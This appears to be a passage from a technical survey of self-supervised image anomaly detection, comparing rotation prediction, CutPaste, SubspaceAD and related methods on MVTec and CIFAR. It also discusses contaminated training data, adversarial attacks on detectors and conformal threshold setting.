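The shortcut gets worse when the normal data cover many kinds of object, because the network then learns orientation cues that apply to almost all images. Tack and colleagues trained detectors on all thirty classes of ImageNet-30 without labels and tested them on eight other datasets, five of which are shown in the table. Places-365 contains photographs of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches.

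| Anomalies | Rotation prediction, AUROC (%) | GOAD (%) | CSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Places-365) | 52.6 | 51.0 | 78.3 |
| Pets | 70.0 | 65.5 | 85.2 |
| Food | 72.7 | 68.7 | 89.2 |
| Flowers | 87.2 | 82.8 | 94.7 |
| Textures | 89.9 | 87.5 | 96.9 |

Rotation prediction and GOAD barely beat chance on scenes, even though a kitchen looks very different from a banjo, one of the normal classes. Both did best on textures. The shortcut would explain this difference, since a kitchen has a floor and a ceiling while most textures have no right way up. Food fits the pattern less well, because people often photograph plates from above, which also leaves no clear right way up. The poor results on scenes may also arise because some normal classes resemble scenes, as when a photograph of a volcano shows a landscape.

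Predicting shifts as well as rotations did not help, and a detector that did so scored 53.1% on scenes. Scoring by distance, as GOAD does, did not help either, probably because the features of an upright kitchen can lie close to the centre for upright pictures.

Class labels are the best remedy when they are available. An ordinary classifier trained on the thirty labels reached 90.5% on Places-365 with only its highest class probability as the score. The labelled version of CSI reached 94.0% when it averaged its predictions over the four rotations. Without labels, CSI is a large improvement, but scenes remained the hardest of its eight tests. A detector that may receive images of scenes is worth testing on a few hundred public ones before anyone relies on it.

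### A varied normal class

GEOM averaged 78.7% on the twenty CIFAR-100 superclasses, but only 58.0% on non-insect invertebrates and 59.1% on household electrical devices. A one-class SVM on raw pixels did better on the invertebrates, with 65.0%. Golan and El-Yaniv attribute these results to diversity within the normal class. The invertebrates include crabs, snails, spiders and worms, and the devices include clocks, keyboards and lamps.

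A varied class seems to be a problem mainly when its members don't share an orientation. GEOM scored 90.7% on "Vehicles 1", even though that class includes bicycles, buses and trains, which look very different from one another. Vehicles nearly always stand on their wheels, whereas people often photograph spiders and keyboards from above.

The results of Sohn and colleagues on the same superclasses support this. The last three columns all use a density score.

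| Normal superclass | GEOM, AUROC (%) | Rotation probabilities (%) | Same features, density (%) | Contrastive, no rotations (%) | Contrastive, rotated copies as negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-insect invertebrates | 58.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Household electrical devices | 59.1 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| Insects | 65.0 | 64.1 | 66.1 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| Vehicles 1 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 87.2 | 94.4 |

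Contrastive learning without rotations did much better than rotation prediction on the first three superclasses but did worse than it on vehicles. Changing only the anomaly score helped much less than it had with cars, which suggests that the features themselves were poor, as one would expect if the network had learned little from rotated images of spiders.

A user can check for this by measuring how accurately the network predicts the rotations of held-out normal pictures, separately for each kind of object. If accuracy is close to 25% for keyboards and close to 100% for lamps, rotation prediction is failing on the keyboards. With enough pictures of each kind, the user can train a separate detector for each and choose transformations that suit it. Otherwise, the results in the table favour contrastive training with rotated copies as negatives.

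### A scratch leaves the orientation unchanged

The anomalies in these tests belong to a different class from the normal objects. In a factory, an anomaly is more often a normal object with a small fault. A scratched bottle still has a recognisable orientation, so a rotation detector may accept it. Hojjati and colleagues call such faults sensory anomalies, as opposed to semantic anomalies such as a horse among cars. They add that damage to a texture often looks much the same after a rotation.

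MVTec, the standard test for this, has ten object categories and five texture categories, each with 60 to 391 normal training images. It came out in 2019, a year after the GEOM paper, which therefore has no result on it. Sohn and colleagues got the closest comparable result, 71.0%, from the probabilities of a four-rotation classifier.

*CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) reports 73.1% for rotation prediction on MVTec, while Sohn and colleagues reached 86.3%. Both trained a ResNet-18 with a projection head and scored pictures by the density of its features. The lower figure comes from a network trained on whole pictures, and the higher one from a network trained on 32×32-pixel patches, with the most anomalous patch deciding the score. A scratch takes up much more of a patch than of a whole picture, which probably explains most of the gap. The patch-based detector still did worse on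 textures (81.0%) than on objects (89.0%).

The whole-picture detector scored lowest on carpets (29.7%) and screws (35.8%). Li and colleagues attribute some of its failures to unaligned objects, such as screws, which lie at different angles. Carpets have no upright direction either. If the detector can't tell how a picture was rotated, its features will be uninformative, but that doesn't explain why the scores fall so far below 50%. Two detectors that don't use rotation scored even lower on screws, at 17.6% and 11.3%, so the pictures themselves may be part of the cause. Reversing the score would have helped in these cases, but finding that out would have required labelled defects.

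Rotation prediction scored only 71.8% on the capsules even though they are aligned, so alignment alone isn't enough. Li and colleagues suspect that a network trained to predict geometric transformations learns about objects but not about regularity, such as whether a pattern continues without a break.

### CutPaste

CutPaste replaces rotation with a task about regularity:

1. Cut a small rectangle of random size and shape out of a normal picture.
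2. Optionally rotate the rectangle or change its colours.
3. Paste it somewhere else in the picture.
4. Train a network to tell the altered pictures from the originals.

The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy with two classes. Afterwards, the detector discards the classifier's output and fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of the normal pictures. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, the anomaly score is

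anomaly score(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

This is a squared distance from the mean that counts a deviation more heavily if normal features vary little in that direction.

The rectangle's fill strongly affects the AUROC on MVTec. Plain grey gave 71.3%, random colours gave 76.1%, and a piece pasted from the same picture gave 90.9%. A network can detect a grey rectangle by its colour alone, but a pasted piece has the right colours and texture, so the network has to detect that it doesn't fit its surroundings.

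Li and colleagues also pasted long, thin strips, which they call scars, and reached 93.5%. Their best version reached 95.2%. It trains the network on three classes: untouched pictures, pictures with a pasted rectangle and pictures with a scar. Combining the two kinds of altered pictures into one class gave 94.3%.

| Category | Rotation prediction, AUROC (%) | CutPaste, three classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
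| Toothbrush | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| Wood | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Transistor | 88.9 | 95.5 |
| Cable | 85.3 | 80.6 |
| Capsule | 71.8 | 96.2 |
| Leather | 55.2 | 100.0 |
| Screw | 35.8 | 86.3 |
| Carpet | 29.7 | 93.1 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

CutPaste's pasted patches may simply look like the defects in MVTec. Li and colleagues plotted the features on a two-dimensional map, where real defects and pasted patches hardly overlap but both lie apart from normal pictures. This is weak evidence that the patches differ from real defects, because such maps distort distances. In a second test, they added digits, ellipses and hearts to normal pictures, and CutPaste scored 98.3%. But those shapes are also pasted patches, so the test is close to the training task. The results on real defects are more convincing, especially because all fifteen categories used the same settings.

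CutPaste is a worse general detector than rotation prediction, reaching 69.4% on one-class CIFAR-10 against 91.3%. A horse contains no break in its pattern, so a network trained to detect such breaks has little to detect. The choice between the two tasks therefore depends on whether the user expects anomalies to be different objects or damaged ones.

Someone with only normal pictures can check a detector's sensitivity to damage by drawing faint scratches on held-out pictures and comparing their scores with those of the originals. If the scores hardly change, the detector will probably miss real scratches too. This check works best for detectors that were not trained on similar alterations.

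Hojjati and colleagues describe two related tasks. Puzzle-AE trains a network to restore a picture from its shuffled pieces, and Natural Synthetic Anomalies blends a patch from one picture into another so that the patch has no hard edges.

### Industrial inspection in 2026

By 2021, features from a network trained on other images were already a strong alternative. Li and colleagues got 94.5% on MVTec using EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, without further training. Training it on the CutPaste task raised this to 96.6%. With features from an earlier layer, the same training raised the overall result only from 96.8% to 97.1% and lowered the result for screws from 92.0% to 86.6%.

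More recent detectors can do without the extra task. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, use DINOv2, a large image network that learned its features without labels, and leave it unchanged. It gives 1,536 features for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Principal component analysis then keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variation among normal patches. If the columns of C are those directions, the anomaly score of a patch x is the squared length of whatever they leave out:

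patch score(x) = ‖(x − μ) − CCᵀ(x − μ)‖²

The picture's score is the average over the 1% of patches with the highest scores.

This is the same reconstruction error that can be zero for points far from the training data. It evidently works well if the features are good enough and some directions are left out. When Lendering and colleagues kept all the directions, AUROC fell to 45.6%, because the formula then gives zero for every patch, apart from rounding errors.

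| Detector | Normal pictures used per category | MVTec AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, whole pictures | All | 73.1 |
| Rotation prediction, patches | All | 86.3 |
| CutPaste, trained from scratch | All | 95.2 |
| CutPaste on a pretrained network | All | 96.6 |
| SubspaceAD | 1 | 97.1 |
| SubspaceAD | 4 | 98.0 |
| SubspaceAD | All | 99.2 |

SubspaceAD did better with one normal picture than CutPaste did with all of them. AnomalyDINO, which also uses DINOv2 but compares each patch with stored normal ones, reached 99.5% with all the pictures. Scores this high on MVTec hardly separate the best detectors. VisA, a harder set with twelve categories such as cashews and circuit boards, leaves more room to tell them apart. SubspaceAD scored 93.2% on it with one normal picture and 98.2% with all of them.

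SubspaceAD can fail to detect a missing transistor, because the bare circuit board in its place looks like normal circuit board. It also has trouble with cables in the wrong positions, because each patch looks fine on its own and the detector has no model of how the parts should fit together. Cables were CutPaste's worst category, and rotation prediction did better on them.

False alarms come from normal pictures that vary a lot and from harmless shadows or debris in the background. Given one normal picture, SubspaceAD scored only 80.4% on one of VisA's two macaroni categories. More normal pictures can help, and using four raised the score to 84.7%.

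### When rotation is the defect

SubspaceAD also rotates pictures, but for the opposite reason to GEOM. It adds 30 randomly rotated copies of each normal picture and treats them all as normal, so that a screw lying at a new angle won't cause a false alarm.

Lendering and colleagues made an exception for transistors and did not add rotated copies of the normal pictures, because every normal transistor in MVTec has the same orientation and a turned one is defective. When they tested adding rotated copies, AUROC fell from 96.6% to 89.1% with one normal picture, because the detector had learned to accept the defect. With four pictures, it fell less, from 96.3% to 93.4%. The results varied a good deal between runs.

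Without the exception, SubspaceAD would lose 7.5 points in one of fifteen categories, lowering its mean from 97.1% to 96.6%. AnomalyDINO also scored 96.6% with one picture, so SubspaceAD leads in that setting only if someone knows that transistors need different treatment.

A rotation classifier is better suited to this defect. It learns to tell upright transistors from turned ones, using only upright transistors as training data, so it should confidently misjudge the rotation of a transistor turned by 90 degrees. Transistors were its fourth-best category in the tests by Li and colleagues, although that category also includes other defects.

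A user can test for this problem by rotating a normal image and scoring it. If a rotated part should fail inspection but its score barely changes, the user needs to remove the rotated copies.

### Normal objects at unusual angles

The opposite error is a false alarm for a normal object that is tilted, overturned or seen from above. Suppose a photograph shows an overturned car, and for each of the four rotated copies the network gives 0.97 to the rotation it recognises and 0.01 to each of the others. Because the car was already upside down, the correct rotation gets only 0.01 every time, and the summed negative log is 18.4. An upright car would score 0.12. A picture the network couldn't orient at all, with 0.25 for each rotation, would score 5.55, so the detector would rate the overturned car as far more anomalous.

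Poor image quality can have a similar effect. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to recognise both objects and rotations. Given an upright but very noisy picture of a cat, the network grew more confident that the picture showed a cat but predicted that it was rotated by 270 degrees. It had no such problem with an equally noisy picture of a ship. Tran and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder to predict when a picture has few edges or looks similar in every direction. A rotation detector would probably have rejected the cat picture, though this is a single example from a paper on another subject.

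The individual probabilities help tell these cases apart. If the network is always wrong by the same angle, the object is probably turned. If the probabilities are spread out, the picture may be noisy or have no clear orientation.

If turned objects should count as normal, a detector that uses only quarter-turns can compute the score four times, shifting all the correct answers by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and keep the lowest result. For the overturned car, the 180-degree shift lowers the score to 0.12. This correction requires no extra runs of the network, but it would also accept a transistor turned by 90 degrees. For noisy pictures, it makes more sense to add similar noise to the normal pictures during training.

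### Pictures with no upright direction

Objects in aerial and microscope images have no usual orientation. A ship seen from above can point in any direction, and a cell can settle on a slide at any angle. A classifier that predicts which of four rotations was applied to such an image can therefore only guess, and its accuracy on held-out normal images will be close to 25%.

Sohn and colleagues reproduced this problem artificially by randomly rotating the CIFAR-10 pictures before training. The AUROC from rotation-prediction features fell from 91.3% to 60.7%. Contrastive learning with rotated copies as negatives was unaffected, at 92.4%.

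That second result is surprising, because CSI also treats rotated copies as negatives and did worse on textures when it used rotation. One difference is that CSI has a rotation head, which can't learn anything useful from such data but still contributes to the score. The type of image may also matter, because a randomly turned car still has a recognisable shape, unlike a texture. For aerial or microscope images, it is safest to leave out the rotation head and, if a small labelled sample exists, use it to check whether rotated negatives help.

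### Diagnosing a failure

| What the user sees | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other upright objects pass | Sky, ground or wheels are enough to name the rotation | Cover the object in normal pictures and see whether the network still names the rotation | Crop closely; score by density of features; train contrastively |
| Scenes pass | Orientation cues from many classes also hold for scenes | Score public pictures of scenes | Use class labels if available, otherwise CSI |
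| Poor results on a varied normal class | Some kinds of normal object have no shared orientation | Measure rotation accuracy for each kind separately | Train separate detectors or use contrastive learning |
| Scratches and stains pass | Small damage doesn't affect orientation | Draw faint damage on normal pictures and compare scores | Use pretrained patch features or CutPaste |
| Turned parts pass | Training treated rotated copies as normal | Turn a normal picture and score it | Remove the rotated copies |
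| Missing or swapped parts pass | The detector judges each patch separately | Erase or swap a part in a normal picture | Add a check on the position of each part |
| Normal objects at odd angles fail | The network confidently names the wrong rotation | See whether its answers are all wrong by the same angle | Shift the correct answers and keep the lowest score, unless orientation matters |
| Noisy normal pictures fail | The network can't find enough edges to orient them | Add noise to clean normal pictures and compare scores | Train with similar noise |
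| Almost every result is close to chance | The normal pictures have no upright direction | See whether rotation accuracy is close to 25% | Use another transformation or pretrained features |

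## Contaminated training data and adversarial inputs

One-class detection assumes that the training set contains only normal examples and that nobody has altered a test input to fool the detector. The first assumption often fails because checking thousands of examples by hand takes a lot of work. The second fails when someone would benefit from getting an anomaly accepted.

### How hidden anomalies weaken the detector

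Suppose 500 of a car detector's 5,000 training pictures show horses, ships and other things. The rotation classifier is trained on these pictures in all four orientations, with the correct rotation as the label, so it learns to recognise both upside-down cars and upside-down horses. It then assigns higher probabilities to the correct rotations of a new horse picture, and the detector scores the picture as more normal.

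The cars still have more influence on training because there are nine times as many of them. E3Outlier relies on this inlier priority, but a large network may eventually learn the horses too, after the cars.

Contamination probably does the most harm when the anomalies hidden in the training data resemble those that appear at test time. The two are similar in the CIFAR-10 experiments because researchers draw both from the same nine classes.

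### The cost on CIFAR-10

Three papers measured the effect of 10% contamination on CIFAR-10: one by Yoon and colleagues; *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, by Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022); and *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, by Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022).

| Detector | Clean training data, AUROC (%) | 10% anomalies (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
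| Rotation prediction | 89.3 | 78.5 | Yousef and colleagues |
| Rotation prediction, density score | 90.0 | 84.1 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 88.2 | 84.0 | Qiu and colleagues (2022) |
| GOAD | 88.2 | 83.0 | Yousef and colleagues |
| Contrastive, rotated copies as negatives | 92.1 | 83.6 | Yoon and colleagues |
| CSI | 94.3 | 84.5 | Yousef and colleagues |

CSI loses nearly ten points and then performs about as well as much simpler detectors. The ranking of the other detectors is uncertain because rotation prediction loses 5.9 points in one paper and 10.8 in another.

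### GOAD on network traffic

Bergman and Hoshen added anomalies to GOAD's training data on KDD and plotted its classification error, which is not comparable with AUROC. At every contamination level, GOAD had a lower error than DAGMM, a detector that combines an autoencoder with a mixture of Gaussians. GOAD's error also rose more slowly as contamination increased. Bergman and Hoshen also describe GOAD as generally robust on KDD-Rev and Arrhythmia.

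Yoon and colleagues got a much worse result on KDD-Rev, where the performance of their version of GOAD fell sharply once anomalies made up more than 1% of the training set. With 2.5% anomalies, filtering the training data nearly doubled GOAD's F1 score.

The two papers may define the contamination percentage differently. Yoon and colleagues use the share of the training set that is anomalous. They say the GOAD paper used the share of the dataset's anomalies that went into training, although the GOAD paper describes a share of the training data. KDD-Rev has one anomaly for every four normal rows, and half the normal rows go into training, so 5% of its anomalies would be only about 2.4% of the training set. Yoon and colleagues also replaced GOAD's distance-based classifier and its score, and the original may tolerate contamination better. Until someone repeats the test with a single definition,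 it is safer to assume that even 1% contamination can matter.

### Filtering the training set and retraining

Yoon and colleagues propose a method that removes suspicious training examples while the network is still learning:

1. Split the training set at random into five parts. Fit a simple one-class model, such as a Gaussian distribution, to the features of each part.
2. Score the whole training set with all five models. Each model flags the pictures with the highest anomaly scores, usually twice as many as the expected number of anomalies.
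3. Remove every picture that at least one model flags.
4. Train the network further on the remaining pictures, using its usual self-supervised task.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the full training set, so that a wrongly removed picture can return.
6. At the end, fit a final one-class model to the filtered set.

With 10% contamination, filtering raised the contrastive detector's score on CIFAR-10 from 83.6% to 89.9%, which cut the loss due to contamination from 8.5 points to 2.2. It also improved CutPaste by 4.9 points on MVTec.

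The filter also removes many normal pictures. With 6% contamination on CIFAR-10, it caught 80% of the anomalies, but only 28.2% of the pictures it removed were anomalies. In a training set of 5,000 pictures with 300 anomalies, it would remove about 240 anomalies and 610 normal pictures, leaving a set that is about 1.4% anomalous. The normal pictures it removes are probably the unusual ones, such as cars at odd angles, so the final detector may give more false alarms on such pictures. Someone could check the roughly 850 flagged pictures by hand, rather than all 5,000, and put the normal ones back.

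The next table shows which parts of the method matter at 6% contamination.

| Method | AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 85.5 |
| Five one-class models, no filtering | 86.2 |
| Filtering only for the final one-class model | 88.5 |
| Filtering throughout training | 91.0 |
| Filtering throughout, contamination rate estimated from the scores | 90.6 |

Filtering before the final step gives about half of the gain. The rest comes from excluding anomalies while the network learns its features. The last row uses Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups with as little variation as possible within each. Performance drops by only 0.4 points with this method, so a user doesn't need to know the contamination rate in advance.

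### Training on the suspected anomalies

Qiu and colleagues (2022) use the suspected anomalies for outlier exposure instead of discarding them. Their method gives every picture two losses. For the rotation and shift predictor, the normal loss is the usual cross-entropy, and the anomaly loss is low when the network gives every transformation the same probability. In each batch, the method subtracts each picture's anomaly loss from its normal loss and treats the few per cent with the highest results as anomalies. It then updates the network using the anomaly loss for those pictures and the normal loss for the rest.

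The rotation and shift predictor scored 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with clean training data. When 10% of the training data was contaminated, it scored 84.0% with no correction, 84.4% when training discarded suspected anomalies, and 86.4% with the new method.

Yoon and colleagues argue against training on suspected anomalies because most of the pictures their own filter flags are normal, and a network that learns to be unsure about them may start rejecting normal pictures. Qiu and colleagues (2022) also offer a softer version of their method, in which each suspect contributes half of its normal loss and half of its anomaly loss. The softer version is the safer choice. It tied with the original on CIFAR-10, but on surveillance video with 20% contamination it scored 79.2%, compared with 59.6% for the original and 76.0% for ordinary training.

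### Keeping normal features close together

Yousef and colleagues change the features rather than remove the anomalies from the training set. SimCLR tends to spread normal features over the whole unit sphere, which hurts detection even when the training data is clean, and hidden anomalies make this worse. If the normal features stay in a compact region, a few hidden anomalies should leave less of the sphere where later anomalies can go undetected.

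Their main change is to scale the encoder's output to length 1 before it enters the projection head. The network can then lower its loss only by changing the direction of its features, and in their experiments this kept the normal features more concentrated. They also replaced SimCLR with SimSiam, which matches two views of the same picture without pushing different pictures apart. (For SimSiam, they scale the projection head's output as well.)

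| Training method | Clean training data, AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) | 10% anomalies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| SimCLR with scaling | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| SimSiam | 89.5 | 83.2 |
| SimSiam with scaling | 91.7 | 86.3 |
| SimSiam with scaling, scores combined from several layers | 92.5 | 88.5 |

The last version comes within 1.4 points of the filtering method and doesn't need an estimate of the contamination rate. None of these versions uses rotation, so they also suit images with no upright direction.

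Contamination did much more damage on Fashion-MNIST, where SimSiam with scaling fell from 95.0% to 75.3%. This may be partly because the score measures the distance to the nearest training picture, so one pair of trousers hidden among shirts gives every later pair of trousers a close match. Yousef and colleagues found that distance to the average training picture was more robust to contamination. Combining scores from several layers raised the result with contaminated data to 87.8%.

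### What an attacker optimises

An attacker with an anomalous picture x looks for a small change δ that makes its anomaly score A as low as possible:

minimise A(x + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

If ε is 4/255, no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 changes by more than 4, which most people wouldn't notice. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works out how the score depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. Against a rotation detector, this means finding one set of pixel changes that makes the network more confident of the correct rotation in all four copies.

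Golan and El-Yaniv similarly adjusted a "0" to raise its normality score, but they let the changes grow until the digit looked like a "3".

Attackers can also raise the scores of normal pictures to cause false alarms, and most published tests combine the two attacks. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) compares them on detectors that score by reconstruction error. On one dataset, an undefended detector's AUROC was 5.1% when the attack altered every picture, 16.7% when it altered only normal ones and 93.9% when it altered only anomalies. On another, altering only anomalies lowered AUROC to 33.2%. A combined test can therefore greatly overstate the risk for someone who worries only about anomalies passing as normal.

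### GOAD's attack test

Bergman and Hoshen suggest that choosing transformations at random makes a detector harder to attack. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training two networks, each with a different random set of eight of GEOM's 72 transformations. They then used PGD to alter anomalies so that the first network would predict their transformations correctly. Correct predictions on the anomalies rose by 12.8% for the first network but by only 3% for the second.

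On KDD, the rise was 3.7% on the attacked network, 1.3% on a separately trained network with the same transformations, and 0.2% on one with different transformations.

These results show that an attack on one network transfers poorly to another with different transformations. An attacker who knows the detector's transformations but has no access to its network does better, with a rise of 1.3% on KDD compared with 0.2% for one who doesn't know them. The test doesn't cover an attacker who trains several networks on different random sets and looks for changes that lower the average score. For images, the attacker could train on all 72 transformations. Random affine maps are harder to guess because they don't come from a fixed list, but they work poorly on images.

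The test also measures correct predictions instead of AUROC, so it doesn't show how many anomalies would get past the detector. Even the 12.8% rise is small for a direct attack on an undefended network, which suggests the attack was weak.

### Attacks with full knowledge of the detector

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, attacked the anomaly scores of many detectors directly, with full access to each network. They ran PGD on both normal and anomalous images for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. The perturbation limit ε was 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on MVTec. The last three detectors in the table use adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs.

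| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | MVTec, clean (%) | MVTec, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 94.3 | 10.6 | 63.8 | 4.6 |
| Transformaly | 98.3 | 3.7 | 88.5 | 2.2 |
| PrincipaLS | 58.3 | 33.2 | 63.6 | 24.4 |
| ZARND | 89.7 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 30.1 |
| COBRA | 83.7 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 75.1 |

CSI scores 10.6%, which means it ranks about nine out of ten pairs wrongly and has almost no resistance to this attack. Transformaly, which uses a pretrained network, does even worse, so better features don't solve the problem on their own. The comparison leaves out GEOM and GOAD, but they would probably fail in much the same way, because they have no defence against an attacker who can compute gradients through their transformations.

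### Training detectors to resist attacks

Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the loss as much as possible within the limit ε, then trains the network on the altered images. This is difficult in one-class detection because the training data includes no attacked anomalies.

COBRA, the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, makes stand-in anomalies from normal pictures. It applies at least two strong changes to each picture, such as rotation, shuffling or a pasted patch. It then checks that the result no longer looks normal, using the features of a transformation classifier much like GEOM's, and tries again if it does. The loss pulls each picture towards its own attacked version and pushes it away from its stand-in anomaly. (As printed, the loss takes the log of a difference that can be negative, so the formula needs a safeguard.)

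The choice of stand-in anomalies matters as much here as it does in ordinary training:

| Stand-in anomalies | CIFAR-10, clean AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | MVTec, clean (%) | MVTec, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 10.8 |
| Rotated pictures, as in CSI | 82.9 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 12.9 |
| Pasted patches, as in CutPaste | 69.4 | 53.8 | 86.2 | 70.8 |
| COBRA's mixture | 83.7 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 75.1 |

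Rotated images work nearly as well as the full mixture on CIFAR-10 but hardly help detect industrial defects. Training against attacks also lowered COBRA's average AUROC on clean data, from 90.7% to 84.1% across ten datasets.

COBRA's results under attack are probably too optimistic. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was 92.8% for clean images and 96.4% for attacked ones, and on MVTec's carpets it rose from 60.7% to 84.9% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack can't make detection easier. Either the attack failed to find the detector's weak points or the table contains errors.

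*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) generates the outliers instead. Given the name of the normal class, such as "screw", the method finds related words, such as "nail", and adds phrases such as "broken screw". An image generator then alters normal pictures to match these words. The detector trains adversarially to separate the normal pictures from the generated ones. In the paper's tests, it beat existing detectors under attack by up to 50% in AUROC and had competitive results on clean pictures. However, the method needs a class name and two large pretrained models, which goes well beyond the usual one-class setting.

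The RODEO paper proves, for a simple case, that training outliers should lie close to the normal data. Suppose normal inputs cluster around 0 and real anomalies around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also lie around 3, the best boundary is at 1.5, and the classifier under attack misclassifies 15.9% of each group. If the training outliers lie around 5 instead, the boundary moves to 2.5. Errors on normal inputs fall to 2.3%, but half of the anomalies are classified as normal.

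Adversarial training, which teaches a detector to resist attacks, can also make the effects of contamination worse. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in video, explains that if an anomaly is labeled "normal", the attack used in training exaggerates its anomalous features, and the network learns to accept an even stranger example. It makes sense to clean a suspect training set before adversarial training.

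Detectors built on labelled classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), an attack with ε = 8/255 reduced the AUROC of the highest class probability to 3.76% on CIFAR-10. The paper's defence raised it to 52.65%, barely above chance.

### Rotation prediction in adversarial training

Hendrycks and colleagues found that rotation prediction can make an ordinary image classifier more robust. They added a rotation head to a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier during adversarial training, with ε = 8/255.

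| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial, with rotation prediction | 83.5 | 50.4 |

These figures measure how often the classifier identifies the object correctly. The test attack targeted only the object classifier, not the rotation head, so the gain of 5.6 points does not show that a rotation-based anomaly detector can resist attacks. With TRADES, a stronger defence, adding rotation prediction improved accuracy under attack by only 1.22 points. Other training methods have since done better, and the strongest of the ten classifiers in *Auto-ART* (2026) has an accuracy of 70.69% under attacks with the same limit.

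## Testing a detector and comparing it with pretrained features

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, but a factory needs to decide which parts to pull off the line. Someone has to choose a score threshold for that decision, usually using only normal data.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set the threshold is to keep some normal pictures out of training, score them with the finished detector, and choose a threshold that rejects an acceptable share of them. If 1,000 pictures of cars are held out and rejecting 1% of them is acceptable, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest anomaly score.

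The threshold has to be set on pictures the network didn't train on. A network is usually more confident on its training pictures, so their anomaly scores are too low. A threshold based on those scores would also be too low, and new pictures of cars would cause more false alarms than planned. Any later change to the network, even a short retraining, requires a new threshold.

### The conformal p-value

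A conformal test does the same thing but comes with a guarantee. It compares the new picture's anomaly score with the scores of k held-out normal pictures, the calibration set:

p = (number of calibration pictures that score at least as high + 1) / (k + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 999 cars and four of them score at least as high as the new picture. The p-value is then (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A user who accepts a 1% false alarm rate rejects every picture with a p-value of 0.01 or less, including this one.

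The guarantee holds because, if the new picture is also a normal car from the same source, it is one of 1,000 such pictures and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. This is true for any network and any distribution of scores, as long as the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new one in among the calibration pictures would make no statistical difference.

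The calibration set has to be large enough for the chosen false-alarm rate. With k calibration pictures, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1). For 50 pictures that is 0.0196, so the test can never reject anything at the 1% level.

### iDECODe

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, built such a test from transformations:

1. Train a network on 90% of the normal pictures to recognise transformations, and hold back the rest for calibration.
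2. For each calibration picture, draw n transformations at random, apply them, and add up the network's errors in recognising them.
3. Do the same for the new picture, with fresh random draws.
4. Compute the p-value and reject the picture if it is below the chosen rate.

For rotations, the error is the cross-entropy, so the total is the sum of negative log probabilities. For transformations with continuous parameters, such as a scaling factor, the error is the squared difference between the true and predicted values.

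The scores stay exchangeable if the transformations are drawn independently for each picture. A fixed list also keeps them exchangeable, because every picture gets the same transformations. GEOM, GOAD and CSI can therefore all use the same final step, provided that the calibration pictures were not used in training.

The next table shows the effect of using more transformations. The normal data are all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the last two columns give the share of anomalies caught when the detector rejects 10% of normal pictures.

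| Anomalies | AUROC, 1 transformation (%) | AUROC, 5 transformations (%) | Caught, 1 transformation (%) | Caught, 5 transformations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 92.9 | 95.7 | 84.1 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 43.8 | 48.7 |

The gain comes from combining several transformations. The conformal step leaves the ranking essentially unchanged, because a higher score can never give a higher p-value. On one-class CIFAR-10, with rotations as the transformations, using five instead of one raised the mean AUROC only from 90.8% to 91.2%. Kaur and colleagues also ran CSI on the same type of network and got 90.0%, well below the 94.3% CSI reached with a ResNet-18.

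### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms on normal data but does not ensure that anomalies are detected. A detector that scored pictures at random would satisfy it, yet would catch only 1% of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate. In the table above, iDECODe misses half of the CIFAR-100 pictures even though its guarantee holds. On recordings of everyday sounds, its AUROC averaged only 60.1% even with 20 transformations. Each of those tests had 75 calibration recordings, so no p-value could be lower than 1/76, or 1.3%.

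Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If a factory replaces its lamps, the new pictures differ from the calibration pictures, and the false alarm rate can take any value. Recalibrating on pictures taken under the new lamps fixes this.

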